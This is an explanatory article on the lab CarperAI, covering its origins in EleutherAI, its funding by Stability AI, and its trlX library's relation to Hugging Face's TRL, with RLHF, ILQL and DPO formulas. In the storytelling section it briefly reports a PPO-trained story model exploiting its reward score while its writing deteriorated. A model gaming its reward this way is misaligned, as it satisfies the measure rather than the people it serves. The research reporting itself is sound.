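# CarperAI's relations with EleutherAI, Stability AI and Hugging Face

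## How did CarperAI grow out of EleutherAI?

CarperAI was a research lab that wrote open-source software for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models to give the answers people prefer. Louis Castricato started it in 2022 with other members of EleutherAI, and it soon joined Stability AI. Its main product, the trlX library, began as a copy of TRL, which Hugging Face now maintains.

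EleutherAI is a community of open-source AI researchers. It says that Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded it in July 2020 as a server on the chat platform Discord for people who wanted to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3 in the open. Stability AI is the startup behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, and TechTarget reported in 2022 that it also supported EleutherAI. Hugging Face runs the Hub, a website where researchers share models and datasets, and writes widely used software for loading and training models.

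### RLHF and the missing open InstructGPT

Initial training teaches a language model to predict the next word of a text, which is different from answering a question. RLHF partly closes this gap in three steps. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on examples of good answers.

Next comes the reward model. Annotators look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a second network trains on these choices until it can give any answer a single score. Asking people for the scores directly sounds simpler, but as Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)* (2022) explains, different people's scores are noisy and hard to put on one scale. If an annotator preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ for the prompt $x$, the usual loss for training the reward model $r$ is

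$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer's score pulls ahead of the other's.

In the reinforcement learning step the fine-tuned model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, in 2022 nearly always Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), shifts the model's weights towards higher scores. With nothing to hold it back, the model can drift into gibberish that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty, and the model trains on

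$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL},$$

where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from those of a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

InstructGPT was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained this way, and in early 2022 nobody outside the company could run or modify it. In an announcement that October, CarperAI complained that such models were "either locked behind APIs or not released". A customer of an API can send prompts to a model but cannot inspect or retrain it.

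Outsiders who wanted to build their own already had access to a base model, since EleutherAI had released the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022. Software was a bigger obstacle. OpenAI had released some RLHF code in 2019, and TRL reimplemented that work, but only at small scale. PPO also requires a lot of memory and computing time. Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) point out in *trlX* that a developer must keep the model in training, its frozen copy and a reward model of similar size in memory at once, and that generating the trial answers can take up to ten times as long as a forward and backward pass through the network.

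Data was another obstacle. A typical reward model needed about 50,000 labelled comparisons, which Hugging Face thought was probably more than an academic laboratory could afford. Even in December 2022, its explainer listed only one large open dataset for a general-purpose model, from Anthropic, and a couple of smaller ones for single tasks such as summarising.

### A laboratory with no payroll

EleutherAI seemed a natural place to build an open InstructGPT. In *EleutherAI*, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) describe a laboratory with no formal membership, where anyone could join the Discord server and read almost every channel. A participant with an idea ran initial experiments, recruited volunteers if the results were promising, and could then ask for a dedicated channel and a share of the community's processors. The paper, which Castricato co-wrote, acknowledges the weakness of relying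 on volunteers, who lost interest, delivered late or did not deliver at all.

That weakness led to a slump after EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B. The model had taken a year of hardware shortages and debugging, and at release it was the largest language model that anyone could freely download. In a retrospective, EleutherAI calls April to July 2022 its "identity crisis" and says members sometimes wondered whether the community was finished.

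Much of EleutherAI's leadership had gone elsewhere. Leahy and Black founded Conjecture, an alignment company, which launched in March. Leo Gao, the third founder, went to OpenAI, as did Ben Wang, who had built the GPT-J model. Stability AI hired most of the people with experience in text-to-image models. Others stayed on the server but spent their time on outside projects, such as the BigScience workshop. These losses led to more, because people had come to EleutherAI to be near active research and left as the research moved elsewhere.

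The underlying problem was money. By EleutherAI's account, Leahy had found that nobody could make volunteers do the dull jobs without paying them. Stella Biderman, who stayed, came to agree. EleutherAI was teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, then asking them to use those skills for free. Her solution was to turn the community into a nonprofit institute that paid salaries, but EleutherAI did not announce this until March 2023. CarperAI emerged after the problem had become clear but before that announcement. The retrospective lists it under the identity crisis, next to Conjecture, so EleutherAI evidently saw it as a place its people had gone as well as an offshoot.

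### CARP: a reward model made of critics

Castricato, who combined his EleutherAI work with doctoral study at Brown University, came to RLHF through work on fiction. In October 2021, *Cut the CARP* (Matiana, Smith and colleagues, 2021) presented a model for judging short stories. Castricato was one of the paper's seven authors, who all listed EleutherAI as their affiliation. CARP, short for Contrastive Authoring and Reviewing Pairing, consists of two text encoders, one for story passages and one for critiques. Each turns its text into a vector, and training moves a passage's vector closer to that of the critique written about it and away from those of the other critiques in the same batch. A user can then enter a remark such as "This kind of drags on" and measure how well it fits a new passage.

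The training data came to 1,378,696 pairs of passage and critique, from more than 80,000 stories. To test CARP, the team asked 200 people to read short stories and choose fitting remarks from a list of nine, then compared their choices with CARP's. The largest CARP model, with 715 million parameters, matched the human choices more closely than methods built on GPT-J, which is about eight times bigger. The test was small, with seven stories, all from colleagues, but the participants' wages would have come to only roughly $190 at the stated pay and average completion time. CARP also needed no annotators to compare a model's outputs, since its preferences came from criticism that writers had already given one another, which is probably a large part of why volunteers could manage the project.

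The sites that hosted the stories in the dataset did not want to be identified, and the writers did not want their full texts made public. The team first promised to publish an anonymised version, then withdrew the promise and left the decision to the hosts. A year later the dataset was still not public.

In *Robust Preference Learning for Storytelling via Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, Castricato, Havrilla and colleagues (2022) used CARP's story scores as the reward for training a small GPT-2 model with PPO, running the reinforcement learning on TRL. At first this worked badly because CARP's scores for most passages were middling and gave PPO little signal. Sometimes the story model learned nothing, and sometimes it exploited the score and its writing deteriorated badly. To fix this, the team sorted the critiques into clusters and retrained CARP to choose between a few clearly separate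 labels. Twenty-five readers then tried to guess each story's intended topic. They were right 61.5% of the time for the retrained system, against 48.9% for GPT-NeoX-20B, a model more than twenty times larger that had simply received the topic in its prompt. The six topics were among the easiest to tell apart, and the paper treats the figures as a sort of upper bound.

By the time that paper appeared, in October 2022, Castricato, Alexander Havrilla and Shahbuland Matiana were signing as CarperAI.

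### Two accounts of the founding

Accounts differ on what happened in between. According to EleutherAI's retrospective, Castricato finished a preference-learning project in late 2021 (CARP, judging by the dates) and began to feel limited by working in a single Discord channel. He noticed that nobody in open source was trying to build models like InstructGPT, and in "mid spring 2022" he set out to create CarperAI to fill that gap.

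Castricato himself described a less planned start in *Interviewing Louis Castricato of Synth Labs and Eleuther AI on RLHF*, a 2024 interview with Nathan Lambert for Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects. He said he had tried PPO in 2021 and found the tools nowhere near ready. So he and Havrilla forked TRL to add support for DeepSpeed, a package for spreading training over many processors. They meant to contribute the change back to TRL and "had no visions of like Carper". It occurred to them only after they saw that a usable tool would need a full rewrite that other organisations might want it too, and that they could build a laboratory around it.

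The two versions agree on the people and roughly on the events, but differ on the order. EleutherAI wrote its version within about a year of the founding, but in a cheerful round-up of what its alumni had gone on to do, a format that favours stories about founders with a mission. Castricato was there, but he was speaking almost two years later, and he says several times in the interview that he does not remember details. His version is still more convincing. It is specific about who changed what and why, it makes him look less far-sighted, and it fits the storytelling paper, which still used the original TRL. He may well have wanted an open InstructGPT all along and begun by patching somebody else's library because that was his immediate task.

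### What CarperAI took with it

If the software did come first, EleutherAI's hardware influenced the laboratory's design. Castricato told Interconnects that he and Havrilla were working on the EleutherAI GPU cluster and asked themselves how to make the best use of it. They reasoned that companies with their own clusters could run the code they had built for EleutherAI's. Castricato is the only source for this account, and he could not say how many processors EleutherAI had, only that some came from Stability AI and some from elsewhere. The account is plausible, however, because EleutherAI projects routinely used shared processors, and trlX could work with GPT-NeoX, the software EleutherAI wrote to train its 20-billion-parameter model, for its largest training jobs.

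CarperAI's use of EleutherAI's models is well documented. RLHF changes a model's weights, so a laboratory that can't afford to train its own base model needs one whose weights it can download. EleutherAI had spent two years producing such models. The instructions for CarperAI's library trlX (*Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*) use EleutherAI's GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B as examples. When Havrilla and colleagues tested the library on summarising and on helpful dialogue, they trained GPT-NeoX-20B and several sizes of Pythia, a family of models that EleutherAI released in December 2022 for studying how models develop during training. Their best reward model in both tasks was a GPT-J. Pythia was released after CarperAI was founded, so CarperAI was still adopting new EleutherAI models. Three of the paper's ten authors, including Biderman, listed EleutherAI as an affiliation.

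Like EleutherAI, CarperAI was open to volunteers. Its October 2022 announcement invited anyone interested to join through Discord, and by the time of the retrospective CarperAI had more than 40 volunteers. It also had 13 full-time people, whereas EleutherAI had lacked full-time people that spring. The CARP team remembered EleutherAI fondly as proof of "the kinds of projects that are achievable by randos on discord".

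### OpenELM

The laboratory's second library, OpenELM, started as a replication of *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), an OpenAI paper about evolving computer programs, and had little to do with human feedback. An evolutionary algorithm changes the candidates in a population and keeps the ones that do well, but a random change to code usually breaks it. The OpenAI researchers had a language model propose the changes instead, since a model trained on a lot of code tends to suggest edits that make sense.

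In OpenELM, a language model rewrites a program and a sandbox runs the result safely. An algorithm called MAP-Elites then sorts the candidates into a grid by their characteristics and keeps the best one in each cell, so a search produces a varied collection instead of a single winner. The first test was Sodarace, in which the programs describe simple two-dimensional robots that have to cross a landscape. CarperAI later added images, programming puzzles, prompts and poems to the *OpenELM* repository, with a language model assessing the poems for quality and variety. Bradley, Fan and colleagues (2024) described the library in a paper. Herbie Bradley had also helped to write EleutherAI's account of its own methods.

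An early release, still titled *Evolution Through Large Models* after the OpenAI paper, had a third stage on its to-do list that would have used PPO and brought the project closer to the rest of CarperAI's work. The later repository does not list this stage among its features. The early release directed would-be contributors to the EleutherAI Discord, where they could find the team on Fridays at 20:00 UTC, while the later repository directs them to a channel on CarperAI's own server.

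## Did CarperAI belong to EleutherAI or to Stability AI?

CarperAI had its own Discord server, but well into 2023, people who knew it disagreed about which organization it belonged to. EleutherAI could hardly have legally owned CarperAI before setting up a nonprofit that year. Stability AI was a company with money and a very large cluster of processors.

### "Parent org" or "subsidiary"

In October 2022 Phang and colleagues called CarperAI "a research lab within EleutherAI" that the community had "recently spun up". Castricato, CarperAI's founder, was one of the paper's five authors. He gave his affiliations as EleutherAI and Brown University, but on the storytelling paper that same month he gave his affiliation as CarperAI.

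On 19 October CarperAI announced a coalition to build an open instruction-following model. In the announcement it called itself "the newest lab within the EleutherAI research collective" and EleutherAI its "parent org". Stability is named only in the list of organisations at the end, with no role given. TechTarget's *AI groups work to tune, release large language models* follows CarperAI's account.

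Raza Habib, chief executive of Humanloop, one of the partners, instead called CarperAI "a subsidiary of Stability" in *Humanloop partners with Stability AI to build the first open-source InstructGPT*. Humanloop was a startup that helped companies adapt language models using human feedback. Habib's post is undated, but it shares whole sentences with CarperAI's announcement and describes the model as still to come, so it probably dates from the same weeks. Habib had agreed to a joint project and presumably knew whom he was dealing with, though he may not have seen any paperwork on CarperAI's legal status. He also had a reason to put Stability in his headline, since Stable Diffusion had just made the company famous.

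People further from the project described CarperAI more loosely. On 25 October 2022, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who had no inside knowledge of the project, described it as partly an "AI startup" in his weekly newsletter (Clark, 2022, *Import AI 307*).

Emad Mostaque, Stability's founder and chief executive, called CarperAI "our representative contrastive learning lab" in a November 2022 podcast interview, Weights & Biases' *Emad Mostaque*. But in the same interview he said that Stability wanted to spin EleutherAI out into an independent body, as if Stability owned EleutherAI too, so by "our" he may have meant little more than that Stability supported CarperAI. A month later Mercury's *Emad Mostaque, unleashing AI* (2022), a profile based on an interview with him, listed CarperAI among the teams that Stability "funds and works with", which is a weaker claim than ownership.

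By then people at EleutherAI were also describing CarperAI as separate. *The View from 30,000 Feet*, the preface to EleutherAI's second retrospective, names CarperAI among three groups that had "left EleutherAI to start their own organizations". Connor Leahy went further in an online comment written no earlier than April 2023, saying that CarperAI was "not part of EleutherAI" and was "genealogically descendant but independent". Leahy knew EleutherAI's people, but Conjecture had already launched when CarperAI began, and he said he was no longer in charge of EleutherAI. He was also defending EleutherAI's caution about what it released, which may have made him keener to distinguish the two.

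In July 2023, when CarperAI and Stability released a pair of language models together, McKay's *Stability AI's New FreeWilly Models are The Best Open Access LLMs* described CarperAI as Stability's lab. But CarperAI's Hugging Face page still has the tag "non-profit", and EleutherAI still lists an RLHF training library among its own releases and the trlX paper among its publications.

Castricato's account reconciles most of this. He told Interconnects that he and his colleagues made CarperAI first and that it "joined stability" shortly afterwards. By his account, EleutherAI was the parent in the sense that CarperAI grew out of it, and Stability was the organisation CarperAI worked for. He did not say when the move happened or whether Stability acquired a company or hired a team. Only Habib used the legal term, which is weak evidence that CarperAI was ever a company in its own right. The October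 announcement is no better as evidence of legal status, because it is carelessly worded. It says that the model "was trained" with RLHF, when the partners were only announcing a plan to train it.

### The October coalition

CarperAI planned to release a "chinchilla-optimal" language model that followed human instructions. The term comes from Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model. DeepMind had found that developers were making their models too big for the amount of text they trained them on, and that a smaller model trained on more text could perform better with the same computing budget. CarperAI gave no size for its model. The Decoder's *CarperAI wants to bring a more secure open source alternative to GPT-3* put it at "GPT-3 level", and Habib put it at 70 billion parameters, the same size as Chinchilla.

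CarperAI divided the work among its partners:

- EleutherAI and Multi, a startup that applied language models to business automation, would train the model.
- Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and Humanloop would collect the human feedback.
- Hugging Face would host the finished model and help with demonstrations and evaluation tools.

Habib didn't mention EleutherAI or Multi. He wrote that CarperAI would train the model from scratch on Stability's supercomputer, with Humanloop and Scale handling the feedback and Hugging Face the hosting. The two accounts can be reconciled, because CarperAI was listing the people with experience of training large models, most of whom were at EleutherAI, and Habib was describing the supercomputer. But they credit different organisations, and anyone who read only Habib's post would have thought the project was Stability's.

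CarperAI also listed misinformation and social bias among the known risks of language models and wrote that RLHF "dramatically reduces these risks" while making the models more useful. It called this training an essential step before releasing a model to the public. The Decoder summarized this safety claim in its headline as a "more secure" alternative to GPT-3.

CarperAI's announcement gave little evidence for its claim that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had used RLHF to make models considerably more truthful. The only measurement it cited was OpenAI's finding that people preferred the tuned models' answers to those of models 100 times larger, and people can prefer an answer for its tone or clarity. A year later, CarperAI's own researchers, Havrilla and colleagues, wrote that models remain "prone to hallucination and bias" even after RLHF. Their dialogue experiment did little to test the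 safety claim, since they trained on the helpful portion of Anthropic's data and told annotators not to count a harmful request against an answer when judging which of two was more helpful. With an open release, anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model and undo the tuning.

### What the model would have cost

A rough estimate shows why a laboratory with this plan needed a patron. The usual rule of thumb drawn from the Chinchilla work is about 20 training tokens for each parameter, a token being a word or part of one. EleutherAI's own experience fits the rule: it trained GPT-NeoX-20B on 400 billion tokens and found out afterwards that it had built a chinchilla-optimal model by accident. For a model with $N = 70$ billion parameters, the number of tokens $D$ is

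$$D = 20N = 1.4 \times 10^{12}.$$

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to run the model forwards and four to work out the corrections. The total is then

$$C \approx 6ND \approx 5.9 \times 10^{23}$$

operations. An A100, the Nvidia chip that most laboratories used at the time, can perform at most about $3.12 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second at the precision common in training. Large training runs lose much of that to communication and waiting. If the chips manage 40% of their peak, the job takes about 1.3 million GPU-hours. This is an estimate for a single successful run, with nothing added for crashes, trial runs or the RLHF stage. By the same formula it comes to about twelve times the computing that GPT-NeoX-20B needed.

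Shivanshu Purohit, an engineer who worked for both EleutherAI and Stability, recalled in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 087* that Stability had thirty or forty A100s when he joined. Forty would have needed more than three and a half years to provide the 1.3 million GPU-hours. Mostaque told Weights & Biases that active members of the communities Stability supported could get anything from one A100 to 500. With 500, the work would have taken about three and a half months. Stability's original cluster of 4,000 would have taken two weeks if used only for this model.

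Stability could have afforded the run, but it would have been a large expense for volunteers. Mostaque told Mercury that the supercomputer cost $5 million a month. Across 4,000 GPUs, that is about $1.70 per GPU-hour, or $2.2 million for the run. The cluster had already grown by then, so the true rate was probably lower.

Processors were only part of the cost. The training text would have had to be more than four times the size of the Pile, EleutherAI's public dataset, which held about 300 billion tokens. Mostaque mentioned work on a second version, and CarperAI's Hugging Face page has two small apps named after it, so CarperAI evidently worked on it too. Human feedback was also expensive. Purohit told The Jim Rutt Show that 100,000 specially written samples could cost between $1 million and $5 million, depending on how specialised the tasks were. At those prices the feedback might have cost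 as much as the processors, and CarperAI did not say in its announcement who would pay for it.

RLHF also required a cluster. Castricato told Interconnects that CarperAI typically used around 100 GPUs to run PPO on models of 70 to 100 billion parameters.

### Salaries and processors

On 17 October 2022, two days before the coalition was announced, Stability AI said it had raised $101 million in a round led by Coatue, Lightspeed Venture Partners and O'Shaughnessy Ventures (Stability AI, 2022). It said the money would speed up the development of open models for language as well as for images, audio and video, but it did not mention CarperAI or EleutherAI by name.

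An open language model suited Stability's business. According to Clark, the company released its models' weights and planned to build paid services on top of them. Mostaque expected to earn money by adapting open models to the data of large customers, such as film studios, and a model that already followed instructions would be easier to adapt. He told Weights & Biases that combining reinforcement learning with deep learning was the next big trend, and that this was the reason for having CarperAI.

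EleutherAI had no payroll of its own before the spring of 2023, so somebody else, most likely Stability, was paying most of CarperAI's 13 full-time people. Mostaque said that Stability gave members of its communities employment, benefits and equity. The trlX paper, published in December 2023, lists both CarperAI and Stability as affiliations for three of its ten authors, Maksym Zhuravinskyi, Duy Van Phung and Jonathan Tow. Castricato has said that he also worked at Stability and left in the summer of 2023 to return to EleutherAI. This doesn't prove that Stability paid all 13 people, and Havrilla, the paper's first author, gave Georgia Tech as his second affiliation.

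Nobody on that paper listed both CarperAI and EleutherAI, which makes the two look more separate than they were. Purohit listed only EleutherAI. In March 2023 The Jim Rutt Show introduced him as EleutherAI's head of engineering and gave his day job as research engineer at Stability. He had joined EleutherAI as a volunteer in 2020 and Stability as a full-time employee in 2022. A model that Purohit trained could count as either organisation's work, which helps explain why outsiders found it hard to say where CarperAI belonged.

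In the Interconnects interview, Nathan Lambert guessed that Stability had pulled CarperAI in "probably with the promise of compute", and told Castricato he was saying it so that Castricato would not have to. Castricato neither confirmed nor denied it and went on to talk about engineering. Still, the arithmetic above makes it a good guess. Salaries probably mattered too, since many people had left EleutherAI because it didn't pay them.

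EleutherAI also relied on Stability's processors, so joining Stability did not give CarperAI a new patron. Purohit said that Stability had been EleutherAI's biggest benefactor since the start of 2022 and that most of EleutherAI's research that year had run on Stability's machines. EleutherAI credits the company with "critical support" during its reorganisation. Mostaque told Weights & Biases that Stability had "a lot of control over GPU access" and compared GPUs to "the spice", the substance everyone fights over in the novel *Dune*. He added that no single organisation should have such control for long.

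By the end of 2022, "Stability's laboratory" was the more accurate description of CarperAI, because Stability paid at least some of its salaries and probably supplied most of its GPUs. CarperAI needed thousands of GPUs, so it depended most on whoever controlled its access to them.

### EleutherAI takes several donors

EleutherAI itself responded to the shortage of money by forming a new nonprofit, the EleutherAI Institute. LBCI's *Stability AI, Hugging Face and Canva back new AI research nonprofit* (2023), a reprint of a TechCrunch article, names the institute's backers as Stability, Hugging Face, the design company Canva, the cloud provider Lambda Labs and Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub. Stella Biderman, who was to help run the institute, said that full-time staff could take on longer projects than volunteers could.

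Accounts differ on whose idea the spin-out was. According to EleutherAI's retrospective, the plan was Biderman's, and she worked on it quietly through the summer of 2022. Mostaque described it as something Stability was arranging, and told Weights & Biases that his company was still looking for the right governance structure. Both accounts may be true, since EleutherAI needed Stability's help and Stability had something to gain. Mostaque pointed out that if other people supplied the computing power, open models would get made at no cost to Stability.

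TechCrunch's reporter asked whether venture-funded backers might steer the research. The article cites a study that found a correlation between donations and whether nonprofits spoke up about a proposed government rule. Speaking up about a rule is quite different from choosing research topics, but the worry doesn't depend on the study. EleutherAI had already shelved a plan to build a model the size of GPT-3, for technical and funding reasons, and LBCI partly blames fickle cloud providers. One provider, CoreWeave, had donated computing time in exchange for models that its customers could use.

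Biderman replied that the institute would stay independent. "We don't develop models at the behest of commercial entities," she said. She argued that having several sponsors made EleutherAI more independent, and that being "fully funded by one tech company" would be a much bigger problem. The second point is persuasive, and CarperAI was much closer to depending on a single company than EleutherAI was. But a list of five backers does not show how much each one gave. If most of EleutherAI's experiments still ran on Stability's cluster, as in 2022, losing Stability would have hurt far more than losing any other backer. The institute did at least give EleutherAI a payroll, and Purohit expected some of the people working part-time at Stability to move to it soon.

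## How did CarperAI's trlX relate to Hugging Face and its TRL library?

CarperAI's trlX began as a copy of TRL, which CarperAI rewrote for much larger models. The two libraries then competed for some of the same users, although their developers helped each other and wrote a guide to RLHF together. TRL later gained most of trlX's features and now has millions of downloads a month. Nobody has updated trlX since January 2024.

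### From a patch to a rewrite

TRL was still a personal project when Castricato and Alexander Havrilla copied it. Leandro von Werra had begun it by early 2020 and kept it under his own GitHub account until at least the spring of 2023. Castricato told Interconnects that TRL was "an abandoned library that was very buggy", adding that he meant no criticism of von Werra. Nathan Lambert, who had worked at Hugging Face, agreed that the company wasn't maintaining it at the time.

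"Abandoned" sounds a little harsh, since the storytelling team got publishable results with TRL. But their story model was a small GPT-2, and TRL supported hardly any other models before early 2023. Training GPT-J or GPT-NeoX-20B with it took extra work.

Castricato and Havrilla meant to contribute DeepSpeed support, which would have helped because DeepSpeed divides a model's training data structures among many GPUs, so no single GPU has to hold them all. But merging a copy back is practical only while the two versions share most of their code, so the full rewrite ended that plan. Castricato said the new version was for engineers at companies with perhaps a thousand GPUs who already trained models with DeepSpeed or Megatron, Nvidia's software for very large models.

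trlX's history still shows traces of the copying. Ecosyste.ms, a service that indexes open-source software, lists 337 recorded changes to the code, 40 of them under von Werra's name. trlX's release notes do not list him as a contributor, so these changes probably came with the copied code.

CarperAI's description of trlX obscures some of this. In the library's instructions, CarperAI calls it "designed from the ground up" and thanks von Werra for TRL, "a library that initially inspired this repo". "Inspired" understates the fact that CarperAI had copied code, though the word isn't absurd after a full rewrite. Hugging Face also had a chance to object, because its employee Omar Sanseviero submitted an update to the acknowledgement in late 2022.

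Von Werra got more prominent credit in the research archive Zenodo. Its entry for version 0.5.0, von Werra, Tow and colleagues' *CarperAI/trlx* (2023), lists him ahead of everyone at CarperAI. The list includes usernames such as "cat-state", so software probably compiled it from the code's history.

### What trlX added

CarperAI's most distinctive addition was Implicit Language Q-Learning (ILQL). Unlike PPO, it learns from a fixed set of texts with scores. It adds small networks to the language model. One estimates $Q(h,a)$, the reward to expect after adding the token $a$ to the text so far, $h$. Another estimates $V(h)$, the reward to expect from $h$ before choosing a token. When the trained model writes, it favours tokens whose $Q$ is above $V$:

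$$\pi(a\mid h) \propto \pi_0(a\mid h)\,\exp\big(\beta\,(Q(h,a)-V(h))\big),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the language model's own probability for the token and $\beta$ sets the strength of the adjustment.

ILQL can also work without a reward model. Havrilla and colleagues gave each preferred answer a score of +1 and each rejected answer −1. This worked better than using their reward model's scores, probably because the reward model sometimes scored the rejected answer above the preferred one.

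The second addition reduced PPO's memory use. The model in training starts out identical to the frozen copy used to compute the KL penalty. If a developer freezes the lower layers of the model in training, those layers stay identical in both, so the two models can share them and only the upper layers need a separate copy. CarperAI called this design Hydra and credited it to the DeepMind team behind the chatbot Sparrow.

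The team tested Hydra by training models of 125 million to 20 billion parameters on a simple sentiment task. They could freeze about half the layers without lowering the best reward, and they saved nearly 50% of the memory on the larger models. Freezing all but two layers hurt the large models more than the small ones. The team called the task a toy problem, so the safe number of frozen layers could well differ for a chatbot.

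The third addition was for models above 20 billion parameters. Standard training takes about 16 bytes per parameter for the weight, its gradient and the optimiser's records. That comes to 320 GB for a 20-billion-parameter model and 1,120 GB for a 70-billion-parameter one, while a server with eight 80 GB A100s holds 640 GB. For the smaller jobs trlX used Accelerate, Hugging Face's package for running training on several GPUs. For larger ones it used Nvidia's NeMo, which can split a model in three ways:

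- Tensor parallelism divides each large matrix among GPUs.
- Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a different group of layers and feeds small batches through them in turn.
- Sequence parallelism divides the positions in the text.

CarperAI added these features over several months. According to the release notes reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, trlX gained NeMo support for ILQL in version 0.5.0, in February 2023, and for PPO in version 0.7.0, its last release. So for most of trlX's active life, a company that wanted to run PPO on NeMo had to wait or write the code itself.

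### The benchmarks

Havrilla and colleagues measured how long ILQL took to reach its best reward on Anthropic's helpful-dialogue data. Training GPT-NeoX-20B in full took 156 minutes on 32 GPUs. They also tried low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave the original weights alone and train small matrices added to them, and this took 28 minutes on 16 GPUs. In GPU-hours, the two runs cost

$$\frac{156}{60}\times 32 \approx 83 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{28}{60}\times 16 \approx 7.5.$$

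The rewards were almost equal, at −1.88 and −1.89. Mostaque's figures imply a rate of roughly $1.70 per GPU-hour for Stability's cluster, which would cut the cost from about $140 to $13.

Adapters don't account for all of this elevenfold reduction, because the run with adapters also trained only the last eight layers and used a different learning rate. With Pythia 6.9B, the team put adapters in every layer, which makes a cleaner comparison, though the learning rate still differed. Training time fell from about 76 GPU-hours to 15, and the reward rose slightly.

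The team also asked people to compare the models' answers with those of models given only supervised fine-tuning. In the dialogue task, annotators preferred both the PPO and the ILQL models at least 60% of the time. PPO did slightly better overall, but ILQL needed a small fraction of the computing and preserved more of the model's general knowledge. On TriviaQA, a test of that knowledge, GPT-NeoX-20B scored 25.9% before any tuning, 4.1% after supervised fine-tuning, and 3.7% after further training with PPO. The ILQL version scored 25.1%.

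The team compared trlX with TRL only on features. trlX had all seven features they listed, while TRL had no offline method and only "naive" pipeline parallelism, in which most GPUs sit idle while one works. CarperAI chose the features, so trlX's perfect score is not very informative.

The speed comparison was with DeepSpeed-Chat, an RLHF system that the DeepSpeed team released in 2023. Both systems ran PPO on Meta's OPT family of open models, and trlX was slower at every model size.

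| Model size | DeepSpeed-Chat (samples per second per GPU) | trlX (samples per second per GPU) | trlX slower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 2.1 | 2.0 | 5% |
| 6.7 billion | 0.44 | 0.41 | 7% |
| 30 billion | 0.14 | 0.12 | 14% |
| 60–66 billion | 0.076 | 0.043 | 43% |

The two larger comparisons involve different training methods. Havrilla and colleagues took DeepSpeed-Chat's figures from its developers' paper, and those runs used adapters. trlX trained all the weights at 30 billion parameters and half of them at 66 billion, which takes more computation per sample. The team's word "competitive" is fair for the two smaller models, but the table doesn't show whether it holds for the larger ones, which were the reason for rewriting TRL.

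Castricato's account suggests that trlX did have trouble at that scale. He told Interconnects that the software generating trial answers was quite different from what Megatron required. After each training step, CarperAI had to copy the new weights from one system to the other, and he didn't think it ever found an efficient way to do so. He recalled that at one point around 80% of the processing time went on CPU work. PPO also needed many adjustments, such as training the part that predicts future reward before training the language model.

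### Shared tools and a shared guide

CarperAI built trlX on Hugging Face's other software rather than trying to replace it. Hugging Face wrote three of the eight outside packages that an early version required: Accelerate, Transformers and Datasets. Users could load a model from the Hub, train it with trlX and save it in a format ready to upload again, which gave them another use for Hugging Face's site. Hugging Face was also to host the model that CarperAI's October 2022 coalition had promised.

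CarperAI and Hugging Face helped each other. Thomas Simonini of Hugging Face revised trlX's documentation in the project's first months. In December 2022, Lambert and von Werra of Hugging Face and Castricato and Havrilla of CarperAI published the Hugging Face guide to RLHF. Lambert later said that Castricato had supplied most of the information for it.

The four authors called trlX an "expanded fork" of TRL, which is more candid than CarperAI's own instructions. They said TRL was for fine-tuning models in the Hugging Face ecosystem with PPO, while trlX was for machine learning engineers experienced with large models. They also said trlX could already handle models with about 33 billion parameters and that later versions would handle 200 billion. Havrilla and colleagues later claimed to have trained models with up to 70 billion parameters using trlX.

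This division left trlX with the smaller audience, though it probably seemed sensible to everyone. OpenAI had released ChatGPT two weeks before a public lecture on the guide, and interest in RLHF was growing rapidly. Castricato said that the number of GitHub stars for trlX, which users give to projects they like, rose sharply. But the newcomers were mostly bloggers and hobbyists. He would be training a model of 40 billion parameters when somebody asked for help with one of 400 million. "We almost weren't positioned to entirely ride the hype train", he admitted.

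### TRL catches up

Hugging Face staff were already reviving TRL. Version 0.2.0, released in early 2023, added support for models other than GPT-2, integration with Accelerate and a way for the trained and reference models to share layers. Version 0.4.1, released a few weeks later, added support for adapters and a simple way to split a model across several GPUs.

On 9 March 2023 Hugging Face published a guide titled *Fine-tuning 20B LLMs with RLHF on a 24GB consumer GPU*. Twenty billion weights take up 40 GB at the usual two bytes each, so fitting them on the GPU required compression as well as adapters. TRL could now fine-tune models of the size at which CarperAI told trlX users to switch from Accelerate to NeMo. A later TRL release, *QLoRA RLHF, SFT Trainer and RewardTrainer*, added four-bit weight compression and tools for supervised fine-tuning and reward models, so users could carry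 out all three steps of RLHF in TRL.

Havrilla and colleagues noted that TRL had expanded "in a manner similar to trlX". Hugging Face's developers knew trlX well and may have borrowed ideas from it, but anyone trying to run RLHF on ordinary hardware would have wanted adapters and shared layers. trlX also borrowed from Hugging Face, replacing its existing adapter software with the company's PEFT library in its last release.

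### DPO and the shrinking need for PPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which researchers introduced in 2023, removed much of the machinery that trlX existed to manage. It follows from the two formulas of ordinary RLHF. If training maximises the reward $r$ minus $\lambda$ times the KL penalty, the ideal model $\pi$ satisfies

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + c(x),$$

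where $\pi_0$ is now the frozen starting model and $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. The loss for training a reward model uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, so $c(x)$ cancels. Substituting the rest gives a loss for the language model itself:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

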